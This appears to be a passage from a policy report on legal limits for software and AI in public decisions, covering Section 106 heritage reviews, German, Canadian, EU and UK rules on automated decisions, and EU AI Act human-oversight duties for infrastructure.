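1. **Initiation.** An official at the land agency decides whether the permit is an *undertaking*, meaning a project that a federal agency carries out, funds or permits, and whether this type of project could affect historic places. A transmission line could, because it needs foundations, access roads and tall towers. Agencies usually settle these questions without consulting anyone outside.
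2. **Identification.** The official works out the area the line could affect, including places that would only have a view of it, and looks for historic properties there. A place counts if it is eligible for the National Register of Historic Places, even if nobody has ever nominated it. Archaeologists walk the route and find a scatter of stone tools. A Tribe tells the official about a hill where its families hold ceremonies.
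3. **Assessment.** The official decides whether the effects are *adverse*, which means that they would diminish what makes a place historic. An access road would cut through the stone tools. The towers would not touch the hill but would stand in the view from it.
4. **Resolution.** The agency, the state, the Tribe and the company look for ways to avoid or reduce the harm. They might move the road and put four of the towers behind a ridge, then record this in a memorandum of agreement. If they cannot agree, they can end the consultation, and the agency may still approve the line.

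Most reviews do not reach the fourth step. DeSantis cites a 2010 study that found no historic property in about 85% of the 114,000 eligibility checks made each year.

### Who answers for the findings

The ACHP's *Protection of Historic Properties* (2000), the regulations for Section 106, make an agency official with authority over the project legally and financially responsible for the review. Consultants may prepare information, analyses and recommendations, but the official "remains legally responsible for all required findings and determinations". Work by the agency's employees and contractors must also meet the Secretary of the Interior's professional standards.

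A report written by software would probably have much the same status as a consultant's report. The official could use it, but she would be responsible for any wrong finding, and someone with the right training would need to check it.

Some routine work already goes ahead without an expert. In December 2024 the ACHP adopted a shortcut for certain housing, building and transport projects. Activities on its first list need no further review and no qualified professional, while those on the second require a professional and must meet set conditions. Four agencies used the first list 984 times and the second 22 times in the first reporting cycle, according to the papers for the ACHP's *Business Meeting* (2026). Software could probably apply the first list much as it issues solar permits, because the ACHP has already judged the whole category, whereas a project such as a new 50-mile line needs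 an individual judgement.

### Why a Tribe's part in the review is more than information

Under the regulations, the official must consult any Tribe that attaches religious and cultural significance to a historic property the project may affect, even if the property is on land the Tribe gave up long ago. The official must give the Tribe a reasonable opportunity to raise concerns, advise on which places matter, comment on the project's effects and help resolve them. On its own land, a Tribe can take over the role of the state historic preservation officer, who advises the agency and reviews its findings on behalf of the state's citizens.

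Although a database could hold some of what the Tribe knows about the hill, it could not take part in discussing where the towers should go.

The regulations also treat consultation with a Tribe as a relationship between two governments. An agency may let the company open discussions with the state officer, but the agency remains responsible for its own dealings with Tribes. Even if a language model correctly predicted, from everything a Tribe had published, that the Tribe would object to the towers, the agency would not have consulted it. This reason for involving people would hold however accurate the model became. The Tribe might also change its position once it saw the options, for example by accepting two towers in view of the hill if the company closed the access road after construction.

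Consultation means considering other people's views and seeking agreement "where feasible", but the official can still overrule the Tribe. If a state or Tribal preservation officer does not reply to a finding within 30 days, the agency may move on to the next step. Faster reports could make that deadline harder to meet, because a small office would have more findings to check with the same staff.

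### What the ACHP's platform will do

Planners now have to collect records from separate federal agencies, states and Tribes. The platform will retrieve them remotely, and the ACHP will not hold state or Tribal datasets. It will use Google's AI models, including "agentic deep research", which generally means software that searches many sources in turn and compiles what it finds. The project began in March 2026 with a survey of the available data. Prototypes and tests with pilot partners come next, and the ACHP expects to launch the platform by 30 September 2027, the end of the 2027 fiscal year. The Federal Permitting Improvement Steering Council, which works to speed up federal permits, is helping to pay for the project.

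| What the platform will do | Step | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve site records and information on past surveys | Identification | Survey the gaps and ask about unrecorded places |
| Add maps and satellite data about the landscape | Identification | Decide where to send archaeologists |
| Write a report on historic properties and possible impacts | Identification and assessment | Make the official findings |
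| Simulate the project visually | Assessment | Decide whether the change is adverse |
| Help planners compare locations and routes | Resolution, though planners would use it before initiation | Agree on what to avoid and what to accept |

All of these functions are decision support, and none determines whether the project is an undertaking, which is the legal question at the first step.

The simulation illustrates the difference between information and judgement. It might correctly show the towers as thin lines three miles from the hill, and a planner in an office could reasonably consider them trivial. But if the ceremony faces the sunrise and the towers stand in front of the rising sun, the Tribe will judge their effect very differently from the same image.

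The ACHP's two roles could also become awkward, because it built the platform and people in a dispute over a Section 106 review can ask it for advice. A Tribe disputing a finding that relied on the platform would be asking the agency that built it.

### How advice on siting could settle the outcome

The comparison of routes matters most because it comes first. Suppose the company asks the platform to compare a northern valley with a southern one before applying for a permit. The report shows 14 recorded sites in the north and none in the south. The company chooses the south, signs agreements with landowners and pays for the engineering.

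When the official begins the first step, she can still move a tower or a road, but going back to the northern route would cost millions of dollars and add perhaps two years. A records search has largely determined which valley gets the line, although nobody made an autonomous decision in the legal sense, since the company chose the route and the official will decide on the permit.

The regulations partly address this problem by letting an official carry out or authorise early planning only if it does not restrict which alternatives can be considered later. But a company that spends its own money before it applies may not have asked an official to authorise anything.

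Companies already choose routes this way, often with worse information. A planner unaware of Section 106 might have run the line through the 14 sites, and avoiding them early is better for everyone than arguing about them later. The advice is valuable when the records are good, but the southern valley may look empty only because its records are incomplete.

### When a blank map means that nobody has looked

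Archaeologists surveyed all ten square miles of the northern valley before a pipeline went through in the 1990s. They have surveyed only half a square mile of the southern valley, which is the same size.

If the southern valley also had 14 sites, the surveyed half square mile would contain 0.7 of a site on average. If the sites were scattered at random, a survey that small would find none about half the time (e^−0.7 ≈ 0.50). Real sites tend to cluster, near water for example, which makes an empty result even more likely. The zero on the company's map is therefore very weak evidence that the south has no sites.

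An unrecorded site is a more serious problem than the tree preservation order in the PlanAssist example, which was recorded only on paper, because there may be no document about the southern valley to find.

The ACHP has recognized part of the problem. The platform will retrieve any existing information on whether an area has been surveyed, and the ACHP wants the platform to direct new fieldwork to the places that need it most. A good report would mark 95% of the southern valley as "not surveyed" rather than give a total of zero.

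Even the label "surveyed" can mislead, since an earlier team may have recorded only old buildings. Some gaps are also deliberate. A Tribe may keep the location of a burial ground private because publishing it could attract looters. The ACHP will start with public and non-sensitive data, and has promised security protocols to restrict access to data on archaeological sites and places of significance to Tribes. An early version of the platform could therefore show the least about buried and sacred sites, which a company is least likely to notice on its own. To address this, the platform could mark wide areas as "consult before planning" without revealing what is there.

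Better sensors could fill some of the gaps, so this is partly an argument about accuracy. A satellite may detect the outline of a buried ditch, but it is unlikely to identify a hill that matters because of what people do there. The agency has to ask people about places like that.

### The 2026 Act and the unfinished rule

The rules for these reviews are changing. The ACHP began reviewing its regulations in February 2026. It approved a complete rewrite on 24 July, according to *Three Threats. One Historic Choice for Congress* (2026) by the National Coalition to Protect and Strengthen Section 106. Congress then passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which also changes Section 106. The President signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

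The next day the ACHP announced that it had not finished its rewrite or codified any changes. The regulations published in the Federal Register on 6 July 2004 therefore remain in force, but agencies must follow the new Act where the two conflict. The ACHP has promised interim guidance.

The 2004 regulations do not mention AI, and it is unclear whether the draft rewrite does. At the start of its review, the ACHP asked whether "new technologies" could help streamline the regulations. Many of the 15 commenters who had replied by March thought technology for collecting and sharing data would be very helpful.

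*BAAJA and Tribal Sovereignty After Enactment* (Johansson, 2026) reports that the Act narrows the meaning of "undertaking" and "adverse effect" and gives agencies more discretion early in the review. *BAAJA's Empty Promises to Tribal Nations* (Barrington, 2026) analysed the October version of the bill, under which an agency "may consult" Tribes while identifying historic places. According to Barrington, that version also barred Tribes from asking a court to stop a project that violated Section 106. Congress may have changed these provisions before the final vote.

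If "may consult" survived, an official could read a report from the platform showing no sites in the southern valley, decide not to call the Tribe, and go on to the next step. The legal duty to involve people would then be weakest at the stage where the records are least reliable.

### The cases for speed and for consultation

Schifman and Mackenzie (2026) argue in *Reforming Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act*, a report for the Institute for Progress, that Congress wrote Section 106 as a modest check on hasty decisions and that it has grown well beyond that in practice. Cheuk (2026) reports in *Trump-backed preservation overhaul approved by federal council* that the administration says the existing regulations slow federal permits unnecessarily. Delay is costly because a wind farm, for example, cannot sell power until its transmission line is built. Gibbs (2026) reports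 in *The new bill that could ease Trump’s DC makeover* that the bill's supporters also expect it to lower household electricity costs.

The reformers' strongest argument is probably the one for better data, because better data need not harm the sites. A company that learns about stone tools before it designs an access road can avoid damaging them and prevent a dispute.

The coalition, which has more than 600 member organisations and Tribal governments, denies that Section 106 is a bottleneck. It cites a survey in which 40 state preservation offices handled more than 94,000 projects in a year and took 16 days on average. About 97% of new projects had no adverse effect.

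Both sides could be right. The average mostly reflects small, simple projects, and 3% of 94,000 is about 2,800 projects a year, which may include many of the long power lines and pipelines that reformers care about. The 16 days also cover only the state office's review, so they probably leave out much of the time a company spends gathering records and surveying the route. The platform is meant to shorten that earlier work, which would not require anyone to consult less.

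The coalition mainly objects that the draft regulations would no longer require agencies to consult Tribes about their sacred places before approving projects that may damage them. It also reports that at least 870 projects have gone through emergency procedures since February 2025, some with as little as seven days for consultation, and that nobody can know how many sites the agencies missed. With only a week, an official may have time to search only existing records.

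Some critics of the bill would accept a faster process. The National Trust for Historic Preservation's *Section 106 and Permitting Reform* supported quicker and more predictable permits but opposed the bill's changes to the 1966 Act. The Coalition of Large Tribes' *Permitting Reform Discussion Paper* (2026) accepted the bill's expedited framework and asked for limited amendments, including confidentiality for databases and a requirement that agencies consult Tribes before making early findings. Under the consultation requirement, the company could still search the southern valley in an afternoon, but the official would have to consult the Tribe before treating the result as a finding.

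## Laws on automated decisions by public authorities

Section 106 requires an official to consult people before deciding, but it has no rule on whether software could decide instead. Germany, Canada and the European Union have such rules. Whether software may decide depends in Germany on whether the law leaves the authority any choice, in Canada on how much harm the decision could do, and in the EU on whether the decision seriously affects a person. These rules can lead to different results for the same house extension.

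### Germany's discretion test

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act took effect on 1 January 2017, with a reform of tax procedure, according to Ludwigs and Velling. The text in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* allows a fully automatic decision only if another law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a *margin of assessment*. An authority has discretion when it can choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to order an owner to pull down an illegal shed. It has a margin of assessment when courts largely defer to its evaluation of whether the facts meet a condition, with exam marks as the usual example.

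For example, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets Germany's regional broadcasters issue broadcasting fee notices automatically where they have no discretion or margin of assessment. Households pay a flat rate, so charging them usually requires no such judgement.

Section 35a covers only fully automatic decisions. It probably does not apply if an officer in Cologne signs a permit drafted by software, even if she looked at it only briefly. Building permits also come under state law, and the states have their own procedure acts. The act in North Rhine-Westphalia, which includes Cologne, uses the same wording as the federal Act (Lexmea, *VwVfG NRW Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz NRW*). A federal amendment due in July 2027 concerns electronic documents (Bundesrat, 2026).

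The main objection to this test is that a decision can be difficult even when the law leaves no choice. A German authority generally has to grant a building permit if the project complies with the law. In many built-up areas, this means the building must fit in with its surroundings. German courts generally treat this as a legal question that they can review in full, so the authority has no margin of assessment. An officer in Barnet has discretion when deciding whether an extension suits the street, but an officer in Cologne may have none on much the same question. A German state could therefore authorise software to answer it, although it takes as much judgement in Cologne as in Barnet.

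Defenders of section 35a can reply that nothing becomes automatic until a legislature permits it, and that the legislature can exclude cases that need a site visit. The federal Act also requires an authority that automates decisions to consider important facts from the applicant that the automatic process would miss, and Baden-Württemberg copied this rule into its own version of the Act (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2021). If a homeowner writes on a solar application that a previous owner cut through two rafters, for example, the authority must take the note into account even if the software has no question about rafters. In practice, this probably means sending the application to a person, but the rule does not help if the homeowner does not know about the damage.

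### Whether discretion needs an authorised person

An argument for keeping software out of discretionary decisions goes like this:

1. A statute that creates discretion authorises particular people to choose between lawful outcomes.
2. They use it lawfully only if they consider the case themselves and do not hand the choice to somebody the statute has not authorised.
3. Software holds no office, and no statute has authorised it to choose.
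4. Its output therefore cannot be a lawful use of discretion, however accurate it is.

Canada's directive on automated decisions defines an administrative decision as one "made by an authorized official". In Austria, a person has to approve each decision in an administrative procedure, according to explanatory notes on a draft law published by the Austrian Parliament. England's 2026 planning regulations require an officer to decide applications for house extensions.

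The third step is the weak one because a legislature can change it. The Austrian draft, for example, would allow fully automatic decisions. The argument therefore shows that a council cannot give away an officer's discretion by buying software, but not that a parliament would be wrong to give it away.

A better reason for a parliament to hesitate to allow automated decisions is that somebody should be able to answer for them. If software had refused the Barnet couple's side extension, officials could explain why they trusted the software, but none of them would have weighed the gap between the houses against the couple's need for a bedroom.

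It is fair to argue that applicants would lose little if routine approvals with no objections were automated, because most applicants only ever see a page of standard reasons. The argument is less convincing when neighbours have conflicting interests and either outcome would be lawful, because the losing side can reasonably ask who made the choice.

### Canada's impact test

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four impact levels. Software may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Each level's description covers how long the effects last and whether they are reversible, from "reversible and brief" at Level I to "irreversible and perpetual" at Level IV.

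Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The government's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at the two higher levels. It also proposed that people review the system's recommendations for accuracy and that departments record each time somebody overrides one.

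A department finds a system's level by completing a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The tool, updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. The government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists one system, which helps staff prioritise active claims, that scored 30 points and was rated Level I.

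The main objection is that adding up points can hide the most important fact. The questions on impact carry 52 points, fewer than the 55 for questions on data. A system that scored the full 52 for impact and the full 8 for type of decision would have 60 points, or 36% of those available. It would stay at Level II unless it scored about 26 more points elsewhere, and at that level software could make an irreversible decision alone.

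A department can also lower its score by managing the risks well. Suppose a system has 95 points, or 56%, which is Level III. If the department earns at least 62 of the 77 points for consultation and safeguards, the tool deducts 15%. The score falls to about 81 points, or 48%, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. Rewarding safeguards makes sense, but this deduction may remove an important one, human review of the decision. The tool's instructions are to choose the lowest-scoring answer when the department does not know the answer to a question, so a system can get a lower risk score because the department knows less about it.

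Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, said in testimony recorded by openparliament.ca that departments wanted to know what standard their systems had to meet, but that nobody had developed one. A department can therefore complete the questionnaire correctly without learning how accurate its software needs to be.

Defenders can reply that the weights are at fault, not the idea. The government could add a rule that any irreversible harm puts a system at Level IV. Departments also have to publish their assessments, and a Level IV system needs a review by at least two outside experts and approval from the Treasury Board, which is a committee of ministers. But publication helps only if people can act on what they read. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) criticise Canada's public register of federal AI systems for presenting them as reliable tools rather than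 as decisions that people can contest.

The directive has a clear advantage over section 35a in that it covers advice. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to software that recommends an outcome, or merely summarises a client's information, for an officer who then decides. A federal version of PlanAssist would therefore need an assessment even if officers read every draft.

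However, the directive binds only about 97 federal institutions. It does not cover Toronto's building permits or most other local planning decisions, though a province or city could adopt similar rules. Canada also has no general AI law. *Canada Trends and Developments* (Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last attempt to pass one ended when Parliament dissolved before the 2025 election.

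### The EU's test of effect on a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions by companies and public bodies that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

Authorisation by law is usually the relevant exception for public authorities. That law must also protect the person affected, including by letting her give her side, challenge the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

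The leading case is the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how scoring worked, but kept the weighting of the factors secret and said its clients made the actual decisions.

The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank lends. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

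The Court was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its method, and the bank generally could not explain it because it did not have the details. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person has not objected.

### What SCHUFA implies for a draft permit recommendation

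If a city in the EU bought a tool like PlanAssist and its officers accepted 98 of every 100 drafts, a homeowner whose extension they refused could argue that the draft was the real decision. If a court agreed, the officer's signature would not be enough to make the refusal lawful. The city would need a law that authorised automated decisions and let the homeowner challenge them.

This reading is plausible, but the comparison with credit scores could fail, partly because officers can agree with the drafts without relying on them. If most extensions are harmless, an officer who ignores the drafts and studies the drawings will still agree with most of the drafts. A Verfassungsblog (2023) commentary points out that the SCHUFA ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks use the scores. A court would need similar evidence about how planning officers use the drafts, which the 98% figure alone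 would not provide.

The gap in protection is also smaller when one authority runs the tool and makes the decision, because the homeowner knows whom to ask. The gap could widen again if the supplier kept the tool's workings secret. The CJEU returned to the conflict between giving explanations and protecting trade secrets in a ruling of 27 February 2025, according to Rödl's *France*.

Finally, a permit recommendation mainly rates a wall rather than a person, unlike a credit score. This difference does not decide whether Article 22 applies, because the article is not limited to software that profiles people. But the GDPR protects only people, and only where the processing involves their personal data. A housing company that applies for a permit to build forty flats therefore cannot rely on Article 22, and neither can someone who objects to an automatic change in the pressure of a water main.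 The EU AI Act has separate rules for some AI in infrastructure.

The main objection to the EU's test concerns the word "solely". Palmiotto argues that legal definitions like this miss the many systems that assist officials without fully replacing them. An authority might escape the rule by having an official click "approve".

SCHUFA is the best reply because its test is what determines the outcome, not who acts last. Regulators have also tried to define what the official must do. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands*, the Dutch regulator's 2025 guidance requires the person to consider all relevant factors, not only those the algorithm used. In the Barnet example, the officer would have to consider the gap between the houses even if the draft concerned only the window. The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, adds that human oversight works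 only as well as its design allows.

This reply only partly succeeds. An authority can judge in advance whether it has discretion, but it may learn whether officers rely too heavily on a draft only after hundreds of decisions. The rule may also change. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) proposes amendments to the GDPR, and an accompanying paper lists automated decisions among the subjects.

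### What the UK's 2025 Act changed

PlanAssist comes under UK law, which had its own copy of Article 22 until section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new articles apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026.

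Organisations in the UK may now make most significant decisions about people automatically, with tighter limits for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must inform the person and let them comment, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the result. These safeguards can apply after the decision, which could be enough for a homeowner who wants a refusal reconsidered, but is little use to a neighbour who objects to a wall that has already been built.

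The Act also redefined a solely automated decision as one that lacks "meaningful human involvement", so a decision that an officer approves without reading should count as automated. The Act does not explain how much involvement is meaningful, but ministers may settle that for particular types of case through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Ministers could, for instance, require an officer to read the neighbours' letters, or decide that a brief check of the draft is enough.

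The same Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision is not entirely automated if a person has an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it, so an officer who could have opened the file but never did would be enough to meet the test.

Organisations may not notice that they are making solely automated decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. A busy planning department could start doing the same without noticing. The ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026, according to Stevens &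 Bolton.

The 2025 Act does not by itself allow PlanAssist to decide house extensions. It relaxes data protection law, but the planning regulations still require an officer to decide and bar councils from limiting that officer's discretion. Ministers who wanted automatic decisions would have to change those regulations too.

### The same three decisions under each test

The table applies the tests to a standard solar permit, the four-metre rear extension, and the replacement of the old windows in the listed terrace house. It assumes that the applicant is a private homeowner and that each law covers all three decisions, though in reality it does not.

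| Could software decide alone? | Germany's discretion test | Canada's impact test | EU's test of effect on a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar permit | Yes, if a law permits it | Probably, at Level I or II | Yes, if a law authorises it with safeguards |
| House extension | No, if the officer has discretion | Yes at Level II, no at Level III | Yes, if a law authorises it with safeguards |
| Listed building consent | No, because the officer weighs harm against benefit | It depends on the score | Yes, if a law authorises it with safeguards |
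| Outside the law's scope | Drafts that an official approves | Provincial and municipal decisions | Company applicants and decisions without personal data |

California's solar permits nearly meet both of section 35a's conditions, because one state law removed most of the officials' discretion and another requires automation. Canada's directive would probably apply to SolarAPP+. The official guide excludes software that only applies clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18, but SolarAPP+ also uses a weight limit as an engineering shortcut, and setting that limit required judgement.

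The tests differ most clearly on the house extension. The English officer has to choose between a family's space and a neighbour's daylight, so section 35a's condition rules out a fully automatic decision. Canada's questionnaire might well put the same decision at Level II, because the loss of light in one kitchen is a moderate harm. Article 22 applies to the extension much as it does to the solar panels, since both permits have a legal effect on the homeowner. Legislators still have to decide which of the two an officer should handle.

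The impact test should be strictest for the listed building, since nobody can bring back a window from 1825. But the Canadian tool mainly covers effects on people's rights, health and economic interests and on ecosystems. Heritage is not among the main areas it lists, so the loss of four windows in one house would have to count under the questions about reversibility or the rights of communities, and it might not score many points there.

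Article 22 would protect the owner if software wrongly refused her application for double glazing. If the software wrongly approved it, she would have no reason to complain, and other residents of the terrace probably could not rely on Article 22 because the decision was not about them.

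## AI in the control of power, water and road systems

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law on the safety of AI systems, classes AI as *high-risk* when it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This classification depends on the software's purpose rather than its use of personal data, so the Act can apply to the control of a water main even though Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

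The EU AI Act allows high-risk AI but places extra duties on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. One of these duties is to make sure that people can oversee the system. The Act does not require a person to approve each action, so a water company may let high-risk software close valves on its own.

### Two routes to "safety component"

An AI system can be a safety component because it has a safety function, meaning that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or because its failure may endanger them, whatever the provider intended. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving gas is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if a fault could cause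 carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. AI that only learns when a family wants the heating on is not a safety component, because a fault would mean a cold house or a higher bill.

For infrastructure, the European Commission's draft guidelines largely close the second route. Under them, an AI system counts as a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and performs one of six safety functions, such as detecting a dangerous situation, preventing harm or supervising another safety system. AI that recognises heavy objects on a weak bridge qualifies because it helps to prevent a collapse. AI that forecasts electricity demand does not qualify if other systems keep the grid safe.

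The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page for companies, has more examples:

| Network | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic flow without changing the signals |
| Water | Sensing pressure in the supply | No example given |
| Gas | No example given | Predicting pipeline maintenance, with separate safety systems |
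| Heating | No example given | Robots that patrol a plant and can only detect problems |
| Electricity | Cameras, radar and drone controls that protect a site | Checking photographs of newly installed meters |
| Digital | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting the load on a network |

Under the draft guidelines, a system is in the class only if a national government has identified its user as a critical entity, an organisation that provides an essential service. If two water companies run the same software, the Act's duties might therefore apply only to the larger one.

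Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, also describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. The bridge monitor fits this description, since traffic can cross without it. AI that ran a whole power grid might not fit, although its failure could do far more damage. The traffic lights example suggests that the Commission does not apply this condition strictly.

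The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission published them in May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. They were still a draft in September, with a final version expected by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026). They also quote the Act's original definition of "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends that definition because it risked making too many systems high-risk. According to the new law's recitals, AI that only assists users, saves money or improves performance does not have a safety function.

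### Why a person in the control room does not change the class

A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by requiring a person to approve its output. The European Commission reasons that the class depends on what the system is for, not on whether a person is involved. Human oversight is required because a system is high-risk, so it would be circular to treat that oversight as a reason to classify the system differently.

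Systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they do a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment. A person's role can help show that a task is preparatory. But the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) predicts that the exemption will matter little for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects a power station does more than preparatory work.

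The Commission's examples do not follow this principle consistently. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects them for an operator to check, because it then only enriches the operator's decisions. An engineer could describe the same product either way.

The European Commission also excludes from the AI Act's high-risk class a system that warns a control centre of coming power cuts. It reasons that the system does not act by itself, that it is one safeguard among several, and that a false warning does not cause a power cut. This reasoning overlooks missed warnings. If operators have come to rely on the system and it fails to warn them that a transformer is overheating, they may not check the temperature themselves. This would be an error of omission caused by automation bias, but the Act's duty to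 guard against such bias would not apply because the system is not classed as high-risk.

The other safeguards are a better reason for leaving the system out. The draft guidelines let providers take account of a backup that would prevent the harm if the AI failed. A separate temperature alarm on the transformer would make the missed warning much less dangerous, if the alarm and the AI do not depend on the same faulty sensor.

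### When the duties begin

The duties for infrastructure systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them, partly because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, confirms the new dates:

| AI system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure and the other listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
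| AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems that public authorities were already using | 2 August 2030 |

A private operator may escape the duties for much longer. According to McCann FitzGerald, the Act does not cover a system in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design later changes significantly or a public authority uses it. An electricity company that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for twenty years without having to meet the Act's human oversight duties. A city road authority that installs the same kind of system that month would have to comply by August 2030.

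### Article 14, duty by duty

Article 14 of the Act sets the rules for human oversight. Suppose a water company in Lyon uses AI to monitor the pressure in its mains and close a valve when it detects a burst. The provider must design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The oversight must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and be in proportion to the risk and to how independently the system acts. The provider builds in what safeguards it can and identifies others for the water company to put in place.

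The provider must also enable the company's operators to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults. An operator in Lyon would need to know, for instance, if the AI could mistake firefighters opening three hydrants for a burst main.
2. Remain aware of automation bias. The Act stresses this for systems that give information or recommendations to a human decision-maker.
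3. Interpret the output correctly. "Burst: 80%" might mean that eight in ten such alarms are real, or it might be a score with no such meaning.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The operator can reopen a valve, but she cannot undo the hour in which a dialysis clinic had no water.
5. Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The last duty is harder to meet than it looks, because although stopping a lift between floors is usually safe, a water network may have no state that is safe for everyone. Leaving a valve open may let a burst main flood a metro station, but closing it may cut off a hospital's water. Somebody has to choose the safe state in advance, possibly a different one for each valve.

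None of the five duties requires the operator to consider a burst before the valve closes. In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 14 requires a switch rather than a gate, so an AI system can close the valve on its own as long as somebody is able to notice the closure and reverse it.

### Who is responsible for automation bias

The duty about automation bias is unusual because laws rarely name a psychological tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it puts responsibility in the wrong place, or at least in only one of the right places.

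Article 14 gives the duty to the provider, which controls the screens and instructions. But people also rely too heavily on a machine because they are tired, overworked, badly trained or not accountable for the result, and these causes are mostly under the deployer's control. The provider of the Lyon system can put a clear warning beside each alarm, but it cannot stop the company from leaving one operator to watch 400 valves through a twelve-hour night shift.

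Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read the two articles together, so that the deployer would also have to address the causes of automation bias that it controls. This reading is sensible, but no court has to adopt it, and a company that wants to spend less on night staff has a reason to argue for a narrower one.

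Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a provider may claim to have made operators aware just by stating in the manual that people tend to trust machines too much. They reject this because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also see the opposite risk. A provider that fears a fine might design a system that encourages people to reject its output, and the company would bear the cost of the mistakes. In Lyon, an operator who distrusted every alarm would keep reopening valves when pipes had really burst.

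The duty would be difficult to enforce even if everyone agreed on who had it. Awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong decision does not prove bias. If the operator accepted a false alarm at 3.10 a.m., she may have trusted the screen too much, or she may have weighed the evidence carefully and still been wrong. Psychologists usually detect automation bias by comparing many decisions in an experiment, and recreating a control room for a court case would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that courts would have to rely on experts, who could examine the training material and check the time stamps for signs of inattention.

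To show that bias distorted a decision, a court also has to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from recruitment in which a provider treats selection as fair if every group's rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. An employer interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The selection is unfair by the provider's measure, but the employer may reasonably think that a difference of one person in such small groups proves nothing.

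Warnings about infrastructure are often easier to check, because engineers can dig up a water main and look for a crack. But if an operator sheds load after a warning and no power cut follows, it may remain unclear whether she prevented one or the warning was false.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with it. According to the European Parliament, only one of the Act's harmonised standards, on quality management, was available by October 2026. Even full compliance with Article 14 would not determine whether a decision about a person counts as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

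### Structural design, building permits and heritage consent

The Act's list of high-risk uses covers eight areas, from biometrics to the courts, and only the uses listed within each area count until the Commission formally adds others. The list does not include structural design, building permits or heritage consent. The nearest area is probably essential public services and benefits, but permission to build an extension is hard to describe as public assistance. The product route does not fill the gap either, because it covers lifts and gas appliances inside a building but not the beams and columns.

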